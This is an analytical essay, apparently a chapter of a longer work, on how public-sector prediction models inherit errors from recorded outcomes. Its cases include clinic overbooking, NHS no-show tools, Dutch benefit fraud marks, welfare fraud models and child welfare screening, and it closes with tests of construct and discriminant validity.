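Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, measured the effect with data from a large specialist clinic whose Black patients missed more appointments than its other patients. State-of-the-art scheduling methods made Black patients wait about 30 per cent longer. More accurate predictions would not have helped, since the schedule followed from the objective. The researchers changed the objective so that the program minimised the waiting time of whichever racial group was expected to wait longest. In simplified notation, with $\bar W_g$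 as the expected wait of group $g$, this is

$$\min_s\; a\,\max_g \bar W_g(s)+b\,I(s)+c\,V(s)$$

This removed the racial gap at a similar schedule cost, so the clinic keeps nearly all of the benefit of overbooking. The versions that did not use patients' race failed to achieve both fairness and efficiency. But a clinic must be willing and legally able to use race when it books appointments, and Shanklin and colleagues describe American law on this as unsettled. The new objective also distributes waiting time without accounting for why patients missed appointments. Shanklin and colleagues warn that people who find it harder to get care may stop seeking it, which would add to the absences in the records.

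Some developers read the code as a trait of the patient. *Bringing Precision to Pediatric Care* (2025) presents a model for "strategic double booking" at children's clinics. For video appointments, the model gives a missed appointment a higher risk than a kept one about 90 per cent of the time. Because none of the five most important inputs related specifically to travel, the paper concludes that "innate factors" influence attendance apart from transport and weather. The evidence does not support the word "innate". A parent's change of shift can cause a missed video call as easily as a missed clinic visit, and a young child does not decide whether to attend.

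### Two hospital tools in England

England's National Health Service records a missed appointment as "did not attend". According to National Health Executive, a trade publication, patients missed about 8 million of 124.5 million outpatient appointments in one year, or 6.4 per cent, at a cost of around £1.2 billion.

One tool, from the company Deep Medical, began at the Mid and South Essex trust, where patients had been missing 8 per cent of appointments. NHS England's *NHS pilots artificial intelligence software to cut missed hospital appointments* (2023) describes two responses to the tool's predictions. The system helps patients attend by offering evening and weekend slots to people who find it harder to take time off during the day. It also makes back-up bookings, which, like overbooking, prevent clinical time from being wasted if a patient doesn't attend.

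Missed appointments fell by nearly a third in six months, and NHS England decided to extend the software to ten more trusts. The pilot prevented 377 missed appointments, and 1,910 more patients were seen. If both figures refer to the same clinics, the prevented absences account for only about a fifth of the extra patients, and the back-up bookings may account for much of the rest. These are real gains, but the missed-appointment rate cannot show whether patients with back-up bookings waited longer, as they did in Samorani and colleagues' study.

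Manchester's hospitals use their prediction tool, DNAPredict, to offer help. It scores each appointment from 1 to 100, and staff contact patients with high scores to find out what might stop them from coming. Shelford Group's *How are Shelford trusts working to reduce missed appointments* reports that at one surgical hub the share of high-risk patients who missed appointments fell from 44 to 14 per cent, which let surgeons operate on 2.5 more patients a week. Other changes at the hub may have contributed, but a fall of this size suggests that many high-risk patients could attend if someone helped.

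This success makes the next model harder to train, because the recorded outcomes now depend on staff decisions, as they do in the child welfare records. If the trust retrains without recording whom staff called, similar patients will appear to have a 14 per cent risk and may drop off the call list, and their rate could then rise towards 44 per cent again.

### What "closed" can mean

An absence code at least refers to an event someone could see. A closure code, like the one in the invented housing office, records that the agency has finished its work, which it can do for opposite reasons.

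American police forces that follow the FBI's reporting rules can "clear" an offence by arrest or by "exceptional means". The second applies when the police have identified a suspect, have enough evidence for an arrest and know where the person is, but can't make the arrest for a reason outside their control, such as the suspect's death or the victim's refusal to cooperate. If a force trained a model on clearances to decide which cases deserve a detective's time, it would be counting cases closed because the victim refused to cooperate as successes, along with those that ended in arrest.

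Benefit files also close for opposite reasons. American states resumed eligibility checks in 2023 for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and went on to remove more than 25 million people. According to the health research organisation KFF, about 69 per cent of them lost their cover for procedural reasons, such as a form the state did not get back. Some had found other insurance and ignored the form, while others still qualified. If a state used these closures to predict who will soon stop needing help, its model would give high scores to people who have trouble with their post.

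Staff can also easily change closure codes when their managers judge them by the totals, as Goodhart's law predicts. In 2013 the Independent Police Complaints Commission, then the police watchdog for England and Wales, reported on a Metropolitan Police unit in Southwark, London, that investigated sexual offences. Its officers were under pressure to solve a target share of recorded offences. In 2008 and 2009 the unit encouraged them to take retraction statements from victims whose cases seemed likely to fail, which let them reclassify the allegations as "no crime" and so remove them from the total.

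Units have an incentive to reclassify offences. If a unit solves 10 of 100 recorded offences, reclassifying 30 of the others as "no crime" raises its rate from 10 to 14 per cent. This could cause worse problems than a wrong total if a force later trained a model on these files to predict which allegations turn out to be "no crime". The model would learn which victims officers had expected to make weak witnesses, and a detective could easily take its score as evidence that such people make false reports.

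### When a jobseeker stops counting as unemployed

People leave an unemployment register because they find a job, fall ill, start a course or give up looking. If an employment service trains a model to predict exits of any kind, a jobseeker in failing health may get a good score, because people like them do not stay on the register for long. The service therefore has to specify which exits count and how soon they must happen.

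The Austrian service's model avoided the crudest version of this mistake, because it did not count falling ill as success. Its developers' 2018 documentation set the standard at 90 or more days of unsubsidised work within seven months for the short-term outcome, and 180 or more within two years for the long-term one. But someone who works at a ski resort for three months every winter meets the short-term standard despite being out of work again by spring. As Zezulka and Genin (2024) explain in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods*, people with good short-term prospects were to get only limited support, like those at high risk. A reliable seasonal worker could therefore lose help with finding a permanent job. With a threshold of 180 days in the first year, the same worker might have been in the middle group, which had priority.

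Zezulka and Genin argue that a prediction of long-term unemployment does not estimate how much a programme will help. They were objecting to the case for the Austrian plan, whose supporters argued that programmes are expensive and do little for people whose prospects are very good or very bad. They simulated different ways of assigning places, using Swiss administrative records on roughly 100,000 unemployed people from 2003. Withholding programmes from those at highest risk was no more efficient than giving them priority. Assigning places based on estimates of how each person would fare under each programme produced a better and more equal result than either. Getting staff to use such estimates may be hard, though. Liu and colleagues report that caseworkers in a large earlier pilot largely ignored a tool that suggested the most effective programme for each jobseeker.

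An agency can also aim to find the people in greatest need, whatever the programmes achieve. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, take this view in a study of German jobseekers and measure success as the share of the worst-off whom the agency reaches. They assume that selecting someone by mistake does no harm, which is reasonable if selection brings an interview and an offer of support. Under the Austrian plan, a very poor forecast meant less support, so someone given one by mistake could miss out on a training place.

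Once the target is fixed, interviewing more people may help an agency reach it more than improving the model would. Suppose the agency wants to find the fifth of jobseekers who will be out of work longest, can interview a fifth of all jobseekers, and has a model that explains 20 per cent of the variation in outcomes. Under the paper's simplest assumption, that predictions and outcomes follow a joint normal distribution, the agency will reach about 41 per cent of the people it wants to find. A model that explains 30 per cent of the variation would raise this to about 46 per cent, but interviewing 30 per cent of jobseekers with the old model would raise it to about 54 per cent. The German records showed the same pattern, so if the costs are similar, an agency with a mediocre model may do better to hire caseworkers than to improve the model.

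Sweden's employment service uses a model that predicts re-employment to recommend programmes for people at high risk of long-term unemployment. This serves the aim of helping those people more directly than the government's other aim of raising employment overall. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) shows that one ranking serves both aims only if programmes help people less the better their chances of finding work without them. If a programme would raise one person's chance of a job from 20 to 22 per cent and another's from 40 to 50 per cent, the service has to choose between the person in greater need and the person the programme would help more.

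Swedish caseworkers did not make that choice better than the model, although staff in the Colorado child welfare trial seem to have done so. The Swedish booking system assigns jobseekers to caseworkers more or less at random, so Rambjer could estimate what would have happened if staff had always followed the recommendation. Among people left to search on their own, the employment rate was 1.3 percentage points lower than under the model's choices, which means that staff had left more people who needed a programme without one. Only a fifth of caseworkers did better than the model by this measure. Staff did not make up for this by picking people who would benefit more from a programme, since overall employment was lower where caseworkers departed from the recommendations more often.

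## How old database schemas hide the error

A database schema lists the values a field permits, but not when staff should use each one. With an older database, the people who decided that may have retired, so a model's developer often has nobody to ask. If the office has changed its rule for entering "yes" three times, the column can still pass every automatic check, and training software will treat every "yes" as the same kind of event.

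Such databases are easy to find. In Britain, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (June 2026) found that outdated and insecure systems were common across the public sector. The UK government's *State of digital government review* estimated that legacy (outdated) technology made up 28 per cent of central government's systems in 2024, up from 26 per cent a year earlier. In police forces and NHS trusts, the share ranged from 10 per cent to 60–70 per cent. Public bodies do not measure this consistently, and the UK government's *Understanding our digital systems* listed better data on legacy technology as a task for autumn 2026. According to UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026), ministers have promised an action plan by the end of the year for a taskforce on modernisation.

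These figures count old systems, not fields whose meaning nobody remembers. A well-documented database from the 1970s may be safer to train on than a new one with unexplained codes. Replacing a system can also destroy meaning, because someone has to decide which new code replaces each old one. The Police National Computer, Britain's main database of criminal records, dates from 1974, and all front-line forces still used it in 2023, according to the National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2023). The Home Office began piloting its replacement in September 2025, according to the UK government's *Upgrading outdated legacy systems*. If the new system merges two old codes, anyone who trains on the converted records won't be able to tell them apart.

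### Codes that change under the same name

Vaithianathan and colleagues, who developed Allegheny County's child welfare screening tool, ran into this problem within two years. They had trained the first version on records from 2010 to 2014, and the county began using it on live data in August 2016. By the time they built the second version, the health systems that supplied the data had changed how they defined and grouped behavioural health diagnoses. The developers lacked the information to convert the old categories into the new ones, so they dropped most of these fields. They also dropped all records of public benefits, such as food assistance, because these no longer matched the earlier data.

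Suppose a diagnosis code once covered 100 parents, 20 of whom later had a child removed. The health service then widens the code to include 200 more parents with milder symptoms, 10 of whom have a child removed. A model trained on the old records gives all 300 parents a 20 per cent chance of removal, but the actual rate is now 10 per cent (30 in 300). Testing the model on held-out records from before the change will not reveal the error.

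The developers kept two simpler behavioural health fields for each person, which recorded whether they had ever used a service and how many days had passed since the last time. These fields can remain usable when diagnostic categories change because they depend only on whether and when a person used a service. However, the first field has the same value for someone who had one counselling session as for someone who had ten years of hospital treatment.

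Developers can drop a predictor whose meaning has changed, but they cannot drop the target. The target here, "placed in foster care", probably changed meaning when the county's removals after investigations fell by a third in about four years.

### Zeros that nobody observed

The first version of the tool also had a fault in its live data. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that some database queries wrongly returned 0 for counts and yes-or-no fields, so a family with several earlier reports could enter the model as having none. Because zero is a valid count, a check for invalid entries would have missed the error. The developers' original tests could not have caught it either, because it arose only when the county ran the tool on new calls.

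Some other mismatches came from ordinary casework. Staff might name one adult as the alleged perpetrator when a call arrives and a different adult later, so the inputs for the same report depend on when someone runs the model.

Most of the scores that staff saw were right or nearly right. When a score was wrong, De-Arteaga and colleagues could compare the screeners' decision with the correct score. They studied 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017 over which staff had discretion. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low and about 30 per cent of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose score was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

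Staff were worse at catching scores that were too high. The tool labelled a report a "mandatory" investigation if a child's placement score was 18 or more, and a screener then needed a supervisor's approval to close it. Staff investigated 66 per cent of the reports with this label, and 57 per cent of those given it only because of the fault.

Screeners could notice that something was wrong because they heard the call and could look up the family's history. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. The tool showed only the score. If it had listed the inputs, someone might have spotted the false zeros, but staff might also have trusted the list and stopped looking at the records.

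This is encouraging evidence about wrong inputs, but it has little bearing on wrong targets. The study counted a score as correct if it was the one the model should have produced, so it shows that staff could tell when the tool wasn't working as designed. If the tool was designed to treat removal as if it were harm, the family's file won't contain a correct score for the screener to find.

### The Dutch mark for intent

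The false zeros were a technical fault, but the Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, turned missing information into a finding as a matter of policy. It pays benefits for childcare and rent in advance, based on what people report about their circumstances, and settles the amount later. According to its staff instruction *Werkinstructie bepalen Opzet of Grove Schuld (OGS) (TG304)* (2017), about a third of recipients have to repay some or all of the money. They automatically get a standard payment plan.

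People who could not afford the standard payment plan could ask for one that fitted their means, unless their debt was marked "opzet/grove schuld", meaning intent or gross negligence. A government answer to the Tweede Kamer in the 2019–20 session refers to this refusal of personal payment plans. A family whose debt was marked this way could therefore have to repay more each month than it could spare.

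The authority had no direct record of whether a person had acted with intent. Its instructions let staff rely on suspicions that were based on facts and that the person had not adequately disproved. If a parent had not answered requests for information, the Belastingdienst instructed staff to assume that no childcare had taken place, and to conclude from this that the parent had acted with intent or gross negligence. A parent who never received the letters would therefore get the same mark as one who had invented a childminder.

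As a safeguard, the instruction required staff to make sure that the authority had asked for the information and, if a parent had sent the wrong papers, to check whether the authority had explained what was needed. But part of the purpose was to be able to prove that the parent had received enough warnings.

For rent benefit, the evidence was at least something the person had done. In an example from another Belastingdienst instruction, someone pays €750 in rent, which is too high to qualify, but claims to pay €650 and gets the mark. The lower figure may well be a lie, but it could also come from an old contract, and the field would look the same in either case.

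In February 2016, officials drew up a faster procedure to clear a backlog. Until then, staff had assessed childcare debts above €1,500 for intent or gross negligence. Under the new procedure, every childcare debt above €3,000 for a single year would be marked as intent or gross negligence without further checks, and parents with smaller debts would get a repayment plan based on what they could pay. The size of the debt would therefore decide who got the mark, even if a parent who owed €3,100 had honestly misjudged the year's childcare and one who owed €2,900 had lied.

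The threshold also affects families differently depending on the size of their benefit. A family that receives €12,000 a year for childcare crosses it if a quarter of the claim is wrong, while a family that receives €4,000 crosses it only if three quarters is wrong. A model trained to predict the mark under this rule would partly predict who gets the most childcare benefit.

An analyst who exported the column years later would see only "yes" and "no". Marks on debts between €1,500 and €3,000 would become rarer after the change, which would make it look as though parents with small debts had become more honest. The analyst would need to know about the backlog to interpret the drop correctly.

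Belastingdienst's *Wijziging Leidraad Invordering 2008* (2020) revised how the government collected debts that carried the mark. According to the Dutch government auditor's report *Grensbedragen O/GS en MSNP* (2021), the state secretary told parliament in November 2020 that the authority had often applied the mark to parents wrongly. By then the government had decided to compensate parents harmed by a wrongly applied mark.

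### One race field with several sources

Agencies also rely on old fields when they check a model for bias, and the race field in Michigan's child protection records shows how uncertain such a check can be. According to *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2024), hotline screeners do not ask callers about a child's race. They see the code from any earlier case, and if there is none, the system fills in the race the family reported when it applied for state benefits. An investigator can change the code at any point. The research data contain one value per child and no history of changes, so an analyst cannot tell who chose it.

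A blank in this field also has a meaning. Race is missing for fewer than 10 per cent of calls, and the state believes that most of these calls concern Native American children. Once a screener establishes that a child is Native American, questions of jurisdiction arise and the screener enters no further details on race. If the state is right, an analyst who deletes rows with missing values, a routine step in preparing data, would mostly be deleting records of Native American children.

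To check the codes' accuracy, the researchers linked 220,832 investigations from 2008 to 2017 with public school records, in which parents state their child's race. The school records keep every race a parent selects, while the child protection system stores one value, such as "multiracial". The researchers therefore counted a child as Black or White in the school data only if the parent had selected no other race.

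About 9 per cent of the White children and 11 per cent of the Black children had a different code in the child protection records, usually "multiracial" or "other". Yet both systems classed 59 per cent of all children as White and 23 per cent as Black, because errors in one direction offset errors in the other. Anyone who compared only these totals would have concluded that the two fields agreed.

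The errors matter because studies of racial disparity often leave out children coded as multiracial or "other". Michigan assigns investigators by rotation, which is close to random, and Baron and colleagues used this to estimate how investigators treated children with the same risk. They defined risk as whether a child left at home would face another investigation within six months. Among children who would, investigators placed Black children in foster care 8.3 percentage points more often than White children, based on the race their parents had reported. About 2 of those points, or 24 per cent of the gap, came from children coded as multiracial or "other", so an analysis using the agency's race field would have missed them.

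The 24 per cent is imprecise because the standard error on the total gap is 3.7 points. The outcome is also an agency record, so it has the problems that the Allegheny developers found in re-referral. But the finding that codes often disagree does not depend on either estimate. The miscoded Black children seemed, if anything, slightly less at risk than the others, which does not fit the suspicion that investigators recoded high-risk Black children to hide discrimination.

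### Fuller files for people who use public services

An entry can be accurate for one person and empty for another without any change in the field's definition. American agencies often hold medical claims for people on Medicaid but not for people with private insurance. A zero under "mental health visits" then means no visits for the first group and often no information for the second. Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024), in *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*, write the recorded value $X$ as

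$$X=\xi Z$$

where $Z$ is the true number of visits and $\xi$ is 1 if they reach the public records and 0 if they do not. Ordinary methods for missing data assume that the gaps are visible. Here $\xi$ is unknown, so nobody can tell a true zero from a gap.

In a hypothetical county, 1,000 parents have public insurance and 1,000 have private insurance. In each group, 100 parents have had mental health treatment. In both groups, 20 per cent of treated parents later have a child removed, compared with 5 per cent of untreated parents. But the county's database shows treatment only for the publicly insured.

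A model trained on these records gives the 100 parents with recorded treatment a score of 0.20 and everyone else 0.058. If the agency visits the 100 families with the highest scores, all of them will have public insurance. Both scores will match the frequency of removals in held-out data. The score of 0.058 is an average over 1,900 parents, which hides the 100 privately insured parents who had treatment.

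Akpinar and colleagues proved that in a linear model, gaps in a field reduce the weight the model gives that field and shift weight to correlated fields. In theory, this can raise or lower the number of people selected from the group with more gaps. If every field raises the predicted risk and the fields tend to rise together, the group with more gaps will always be under-selected at high thresholds. The researchers think the conditions needed for over-selection are uncommon in practice.

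Their experiments mostly agreed. They took public datasets, replaced up to 90 per cent of one column's values with zeros for one group, and retrained the model. In the data on Florida defendants from the COMPAS dispute, when they deleted earlier offences for defendants who were not Black, the model selected fewer of those defendants and more Black defendants.

They then used a county's confidential records on newborn babies to build a model like Allegheny's tool for newborns. When they set all behavioural health fields to zero for mothers without Medicaid, the model selected families on Medicaid about 10 per cent more often. The original data probably already lacked many records of private treatment, so the full effect of uneven records could be larger. Whether the extra selections harm anyone depends on how the scores are used. Allegheny uses its newborn model to offer voluntary support,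 but an agency could use the same scores to decide whom to investigate.

Dropping the uneven fields, the obvious fix, can introduce other disparities. When the researchers removed the behavioural health fields from their newborn model, the disparity between families with and without Medicaid reversed, and the model selected considerably more Black families at overall selection rates below about 7 per cent. The writer Virginia Eubanks argued in 2018 that Allegheny's screening tool unfairly targeted poor families because it relied on data about people who use public services. The newborn model's results suggest that Allegheny's decision to drop its benefit fields may have made selection either fairer or less fair, and the list of dropped fields is not enough to tell which.

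Akpinar and colleagues propose a correction that first estimates how often true values reach the records, perhaps from a private insurer's data. It then adjusts the training for false zeros and replaces each recorded zero with the expected true value, $E[Z\mid X=0]$. In the invented county, a privately insured parent with a zero has a 10 per cent chance of having had treatment, so the corrected score is $0.05+0.10\times0.15=0.065$. The average for this group is now right, but the 100 treated parents in it still score 0.065 instead of 0.20, and the agency still visits only publicly insured families. The correction did much better in the researchers' tests on the COMPAS data, where it reduced the disparity considerably with no visible loss of accuracy. In those tests, other fields helped to identify the people with gaps in their records, and the researchers had created the gaps themselves.

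### Could the field names have warned Rotterdam?

Finding any of these problems requires looking behind the column names. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that Rotterdam could have foreseen the biases of its welfare fraud model by doing this before using it. They read the model's list of inputs alongside the history of Dutch welfare, which had long treated a household with a male earner as the norm. State-funded research in the 1970s had linked Surinamese and Antillean families with single motherhood and reliance on benefits. In their view, the model's typical suspect, a migrant woman who had become a mother young, was already familiar in welfare policy before anyone trained a model.

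In 2021, the city published the relative importance of the model's inputs, scaled so that the most important scored 100, and listed the inputs it had removed that year.

| Input to Rotterdam's model | Relative importance | Removed in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 100.0 | No |
| Days since the city imposed a language requirement | 15.2 | Yes |
| Days exempt from job applications for medical reasons | 13.8 | Yes |
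| Length of current relationship | 12.4 | No |
| Mother's age when her first child was born | 11.2 | No |
| Number of children | 10.9 | No |
| Being a woman | 9.9 | Yes |
| Spoken Dutch | 3.8 | Yes |

Reading the list of inputs would have revealed much of the problem. The list includes legitimate reasons for not working, such as illness, but van Schie and colleagues found no inputs for how much benefit a person received or whether they met the conditions for it. A reader could also have asked how the city had found its past fraud cases. A reader can make both checks without the training data and before an investigator visits anyone.

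The city calculated a mother's age at her first birth by subtracting her oldest child's age from her own. If only mothers had a value in this field, the model could still use it to identify many women after the city removed the input for sex. A careful reader could have spotted this, but only a test would show how much it affected the scores.

Other faults could not be found without data. Relative importance measures how much a model uses an input, not whether a higher value raises or lowers the score, so the table alone cannot show that the model rated young mothers as riskier. Lighthouse Reports established the direction by running the model. The problem with age was that the training data included so few young people, which nobody could have learned from a column name.

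Van Schie and colleagues also wrote after the journalists had published their results. A reader who already knows which groups scored highly can easily find fields among the 315 inputs that seem to explain those scores. A fairer test would ask people to predict the affected groups before anyone runs the model.

The Dutch police caught the problem with one field before launching their crime forecasting system nationally in 2017. During testing, they used the share of residents with a non-Western migration background to predict where crime would occur, then removed it before the launch. The system still learned from past police reports and their biases.

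Amsterdam's model is a harder case for the method because its inputs left out gender and ethnic background, so a reader would have found far less to object to. Someone who knew the history of Dutch welfare might still have expected the original version's bias against non-Dutch applicants, but would have had no reason to expect that bias to reverse in the live pilot.

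## Tests that show whether the target is wrong

A suspicious list of inputs is a reason to test a model. But testing it on held-out records can't reveal a faulty target, because those records contain the same errors as the training records.

### A model that passes every check

Suppose the invented housing office trains a model to find flats with serious damp, using its inspectors' records of damp. In the north of the city, 200 of 1,000 held-out flats are damp, and the inspectors recorded them all. In the south, 400 of 1,000 are damp, but the inspectors, who make shorter visits there, recorded only 200. The model flags 200 flats in each area. Of the 200 damp flats in the south that the inspectors missed, it flags 20.

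| Held-out flats (invented figures) | North | South, judged by the field | South, judged by actual damp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damp flats | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Flats the model gets right | 92% | 92% | 76% |
| Flagged flats that are damp | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Unflagged flats that are damp | 5% | 5% | 27.5% |
| Damp flats the model misses | 20% | 20% | 55% |

The model misses more than half of the damp flats in the south. A tenant there whose flat the model passes over has more than a one in four chance of living with damp, compared with one in twenty in the north. Yet when tested against the recorded field, the model does equally well in both areas and meets both of the fairness standards from the COMPAS dispute.

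Researchers can measure this effect by deliberately corrupting good labels. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) does this for software that outlines objects in pictures, and calls the result the "biased ruler effect". In one set of photographs, with label corruption at 50 per cent, the performance gap between two groups was 5.5 points when measured against the clean labels and 11.4 against the corrupted ones. At 75 per cent, the gap grew to 17.0 points against the clean labels but fell to 10.0 against the corrupted ones, so a developer with only the corrupted labels would have thought the software was becoming fairer.

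In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) took seven datasets, most of them tables of records about people, and changed favourable labels to unfavourable ones for a disadvantaged group in the training data only. Label bias mattered more for discrimination than having too few people from the group. An agency that responds to a complaint of bias by collecting more records of the same kind may therefore be fixing the smaller problem. But even the "unbiased" test labels were only records. In the COMPAS dataset, for example, reoffending means a new arrest.

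Selective labels can mislead a fairness check in the same way. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis of New York City's stop-and-frisk records. Even when a model's error rates were equal across groups among the people police had stopped, they remained unequal among all the city's residents.

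### Five sources of bias in a target

Guerdan and colleagues explain the blind spot by splitting model building into two steps. In the measurement step, the developer assumes how the records relate to the intended outcome. In the prediction step, a model learns to predict the recorded label from the inputs. A held-out test checks only the prediction step. A developer who simply names a column as the target still takes the measurement step, by assuming that $Y=Y^*$. Guerdan and colleagues also found this assumption in research, where 66 of the 72 experiments they reviewed on people making decisions with the help of models treated the recorded label as the outcome itself.

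They list five sources of what they call target variable bias.

| Source | What goes wrong | Public sector instance |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The field differs systematically from the outcome | A court counts a new arrest as a new offence |
| Intervention effects | A past decision changed the outcome | A struggling student passes after tutoring and looks as if they never needed it |
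| Selective labels | The outcome appears only after one kind of decision | A court learns about new arrests only for defendants it released |
| Selection bias | Past decisions left some groups out of the labelled cases | A re-arrest model does worse on groups whom judges often refused bail |
| Confounding | Something outside the records affected both the decision and the outcome | A social worker acts on what a caller says over the telephone |

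If the agency's decisions cannot affect the outcome or how it is recorded, the only remaining problem is measurement error. So it helps to ask first what the agency did to the people in the training data, and what it would have recorded if it had acted differently.

### Questions to put to a field

Measurement error is the hardest of the five to test for, because nobody has the correct values. Social scientists have long faced this problem with concepts such as intelligence or social class, which they call constructs. A measure's construct validity is how well it captures its construct. Data scientists often have the same problem but don't treat it as one. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) uses another researcher's term, "predictive reframing", for presenting a question as a prediction task when it is about something that already exists but that nobody has observed. One participant in its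 study used a model to score the "authenticity" of students' writing. Whether a flat is damp today is also a measurement question.

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) group the social scientists' checks into reliability and seven aspects of validity. The table presents each as a question about a field, using the "value-added" score as the example. Many American school districts use this score to rate teachers by changes in their pupils' test results.

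| Property | Question about the field | Value-added scores as a measure of teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Does the value stay the same when nothing real has changed? | A respected New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next |
| Face validity | Do the values look plausible? | A swing that large does not |
| Content validity | Does the field cover the whole concept and nothing else? | Good teaching includes things that tests leave out |
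| Convergent validity | Does it agree with sound measures of the same thing? | One teacher scored low despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents |
| Discriminant validity | Does it also vary with things it should not? | Teachers at schools with more poor or non-white pupils scored lower |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict other things that the concept should predict? | Do a high scorer's pupils still do well with later teachers? |
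| Hypothesis validity | Does it fit what researchers have reason to believe about the concept? | Scores this unstable would support few findings about teachers |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people act on it? | Teachers taught to the test |

The answers are matters of degree. A field that fails on face validity is probably a bad target, but one that passes may still be bad, as with arrests, which look like a plausible measure of crime.

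Some of the questions take little work to answer. Britain's Universal Credit system added up a claimant's wages over monthly periods counted from the date they applied. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 in one month and lose benefit. Anyone who knew the rule could have exposed this fault with the reliability question, by working out the income of an invented employee on a steady wage for several starting dates.

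Coston and colleagues turn the questions into an outline for a discussion before anyone builds a model. Staff write down what they would ask an oracle that could answer any question about the future. A child welfare office might ask whether a child will suffer harm in the next year. The staff then list the outcomes in their database and identify the people for whom each is likely to differ from the oracle's answer. For re-referral, the paper's sample answer is that families of colour and poor families are more likely to be reported again whatever the true risk. Staff answer in writing because yes-or-no checklists tend to be based on the assumption that the agency will go ahead. The outline is only a sketch, and the researchers did not test it with agencies.

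A related thought experiment, which Guerdan and colleagues call the Oracle Test, is to imagine that the model predicts the field perfectly and ask what concerns would remain. Greater accuracy cannot remove those concerns. For the housing office's original model, perfect predictions of "closed" would still include every tenant who gave up. The test requires no data, only knowledge of what the field means.

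### Comparison with an outside measure

When a second measure of the outcome exists, an analyst can check whether people with high scores also do badly on that measure. Allegheny's developers did this with hospital records, and random tax audits serve the same purpose. The analyst needs scores and outside records for the same people. Getting them usually means linking confidential files, so an outsider can rarely run the comparison without the agency's help.

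Whether an agency can obtain such a measure depends on why it lacks one. Liu and colleagues distinguish outcomes that nobody can observe, such as all the crimes a person commits, from those that an agency could measure if it paid for the work. Damp is the second kind, because the office could send a surveyor to a random sample of flats, including those that inspectors had passed.

The comparison is only as good as the second measure. Jacobs and Wallach warn that COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other tools trained on arrests, which would give false reassurance. A little algebra shows how false. Suppose two measures each have correlation $r$ with the intended outcome, and their errors have correlation $\rho$ with each other. The correlation between the two measures is then

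$$r^2+\rho\,(1-r^2)$$

If two good measures each have a correlation of 0.9 with the true outcome and their errors are unrelated, their correlation with each other is 0.81. For two poor measures, each with a correlation of 0.5 with the true outcome, the figure is only 0.25. But if the poor measures' errors have a correlation of 0.8, it rises to 0.85, higher than for the good ones. Before computing anything, the analyst should therefore ask whether the same staff, or the same reluctance to report, could have caused errors in both measures. Re-arrest and reconviction can share errors in this way because both begin with the police.

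### Does the model predict something it should not?

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, presents a statistical test of discriminant validity. The analyst chooses one or more permitted outcomes, which are reasonable proxies for the intended outcome, and an impermissible outcome that the model should not predict, such as race. A model may unavoidably predict race to some extent if race is correlated with the intended outcome, so the test checks only whether the model predicts the permitted outcomes better than the impermissible one.

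The analyst starts with the model's existing scores. For each outcome separately, a step called Platt scaling uses a set-aside part of the data to convert the scores into the best available probabilities of that outcome. The analyst then calculates each person's loss on each outcome. With one permitted outcome, the difference for person $i$ is

$$\Delta_i=L_i(\text{impermissible})-L_i(\text{permitted}),\qquad H_0:\ E[\Delta]\le 0$$

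The null hypothesis $H_0$ is that the model predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well as the permitted one. The model passes if $H_0$ is rejected by a signed-rank test, which compares the positive and negative differences in loss between the two outcomes. With several permitted outcomes, the analyst ranks the losses within each person and shuffles the ranks many times to see how often the impermissible outcome would rank this badly by chance. A model that does not pass may still predict the permitted outcomes better, because the sample may have been too small to show it.

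Coston tried this test on a model that uses entrance test scores and college grades to predict whether a law student's first-year grades will be above the median. The permitted outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which it predicted worse than all three permitted outcomes for 45.7 per cent of students and better than all three for 2.4 per cent. It did not pass for race, which it predicted better than all three for 91 per cent of students ($p\approx1$). A second model, trained to hide race, did not pass for race either.

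The race result needs care because 93 per cent of the students in the data were White. Platt scaling does not seem to stop differences in base rates from distorting the comparison, although Coston argues that it does. If the scores came from coin tosses, Platt scaling would give every student a 93 per cent chance of being White and a 50 per cent chance of above-median grades. The average log loss would be about 0.25 for race and 0.69 for grades, so the coin tosses would appear to predict race better than they predict grades. This may be why the model trained to hide race did not pass the test, although its scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with race.

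A measure that does not depend on base rates still supports the concern about the original model. A White student had an 89 per cent chance of scoring higher than a non-White one. A student with above-median first-year grades had only a 63 per cent chance of scoring higher than one below the median, although the developer had trained the model to predict that. An analyst who uses the test should report this measure alongside it.

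For COMPAS, the permitted outcome was re-arrest within two years, and the impermissible ones were being under 25 and being Black. The score failed the test for age ($p\approx1$) and narrowly failed it for race, where $p$ was 0.0255 and the threshold for running two tests was 0.025. A re-arrested defendant had a 70 per cent chance of scoring higher than one who was not re-arrested, and a defendant under 25 had a 69 per cent chance of scoring higher than an older one. COMPAS therefore separated defendants by age about as well as it separated them by re-arrest.

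Even if COMPAS had passed this test, re-arrest might have been a poor proxy for crime. The test can show that a model predicts the wrong thing only if the analyst has thought of that thing and has a field for it. In Rotterdam, someone could have tested whether the welfare model predicted poor Dutch language skills as accurately as it predicted "yes fraud", but not whether it predicted who had received a confusing letter from the city.

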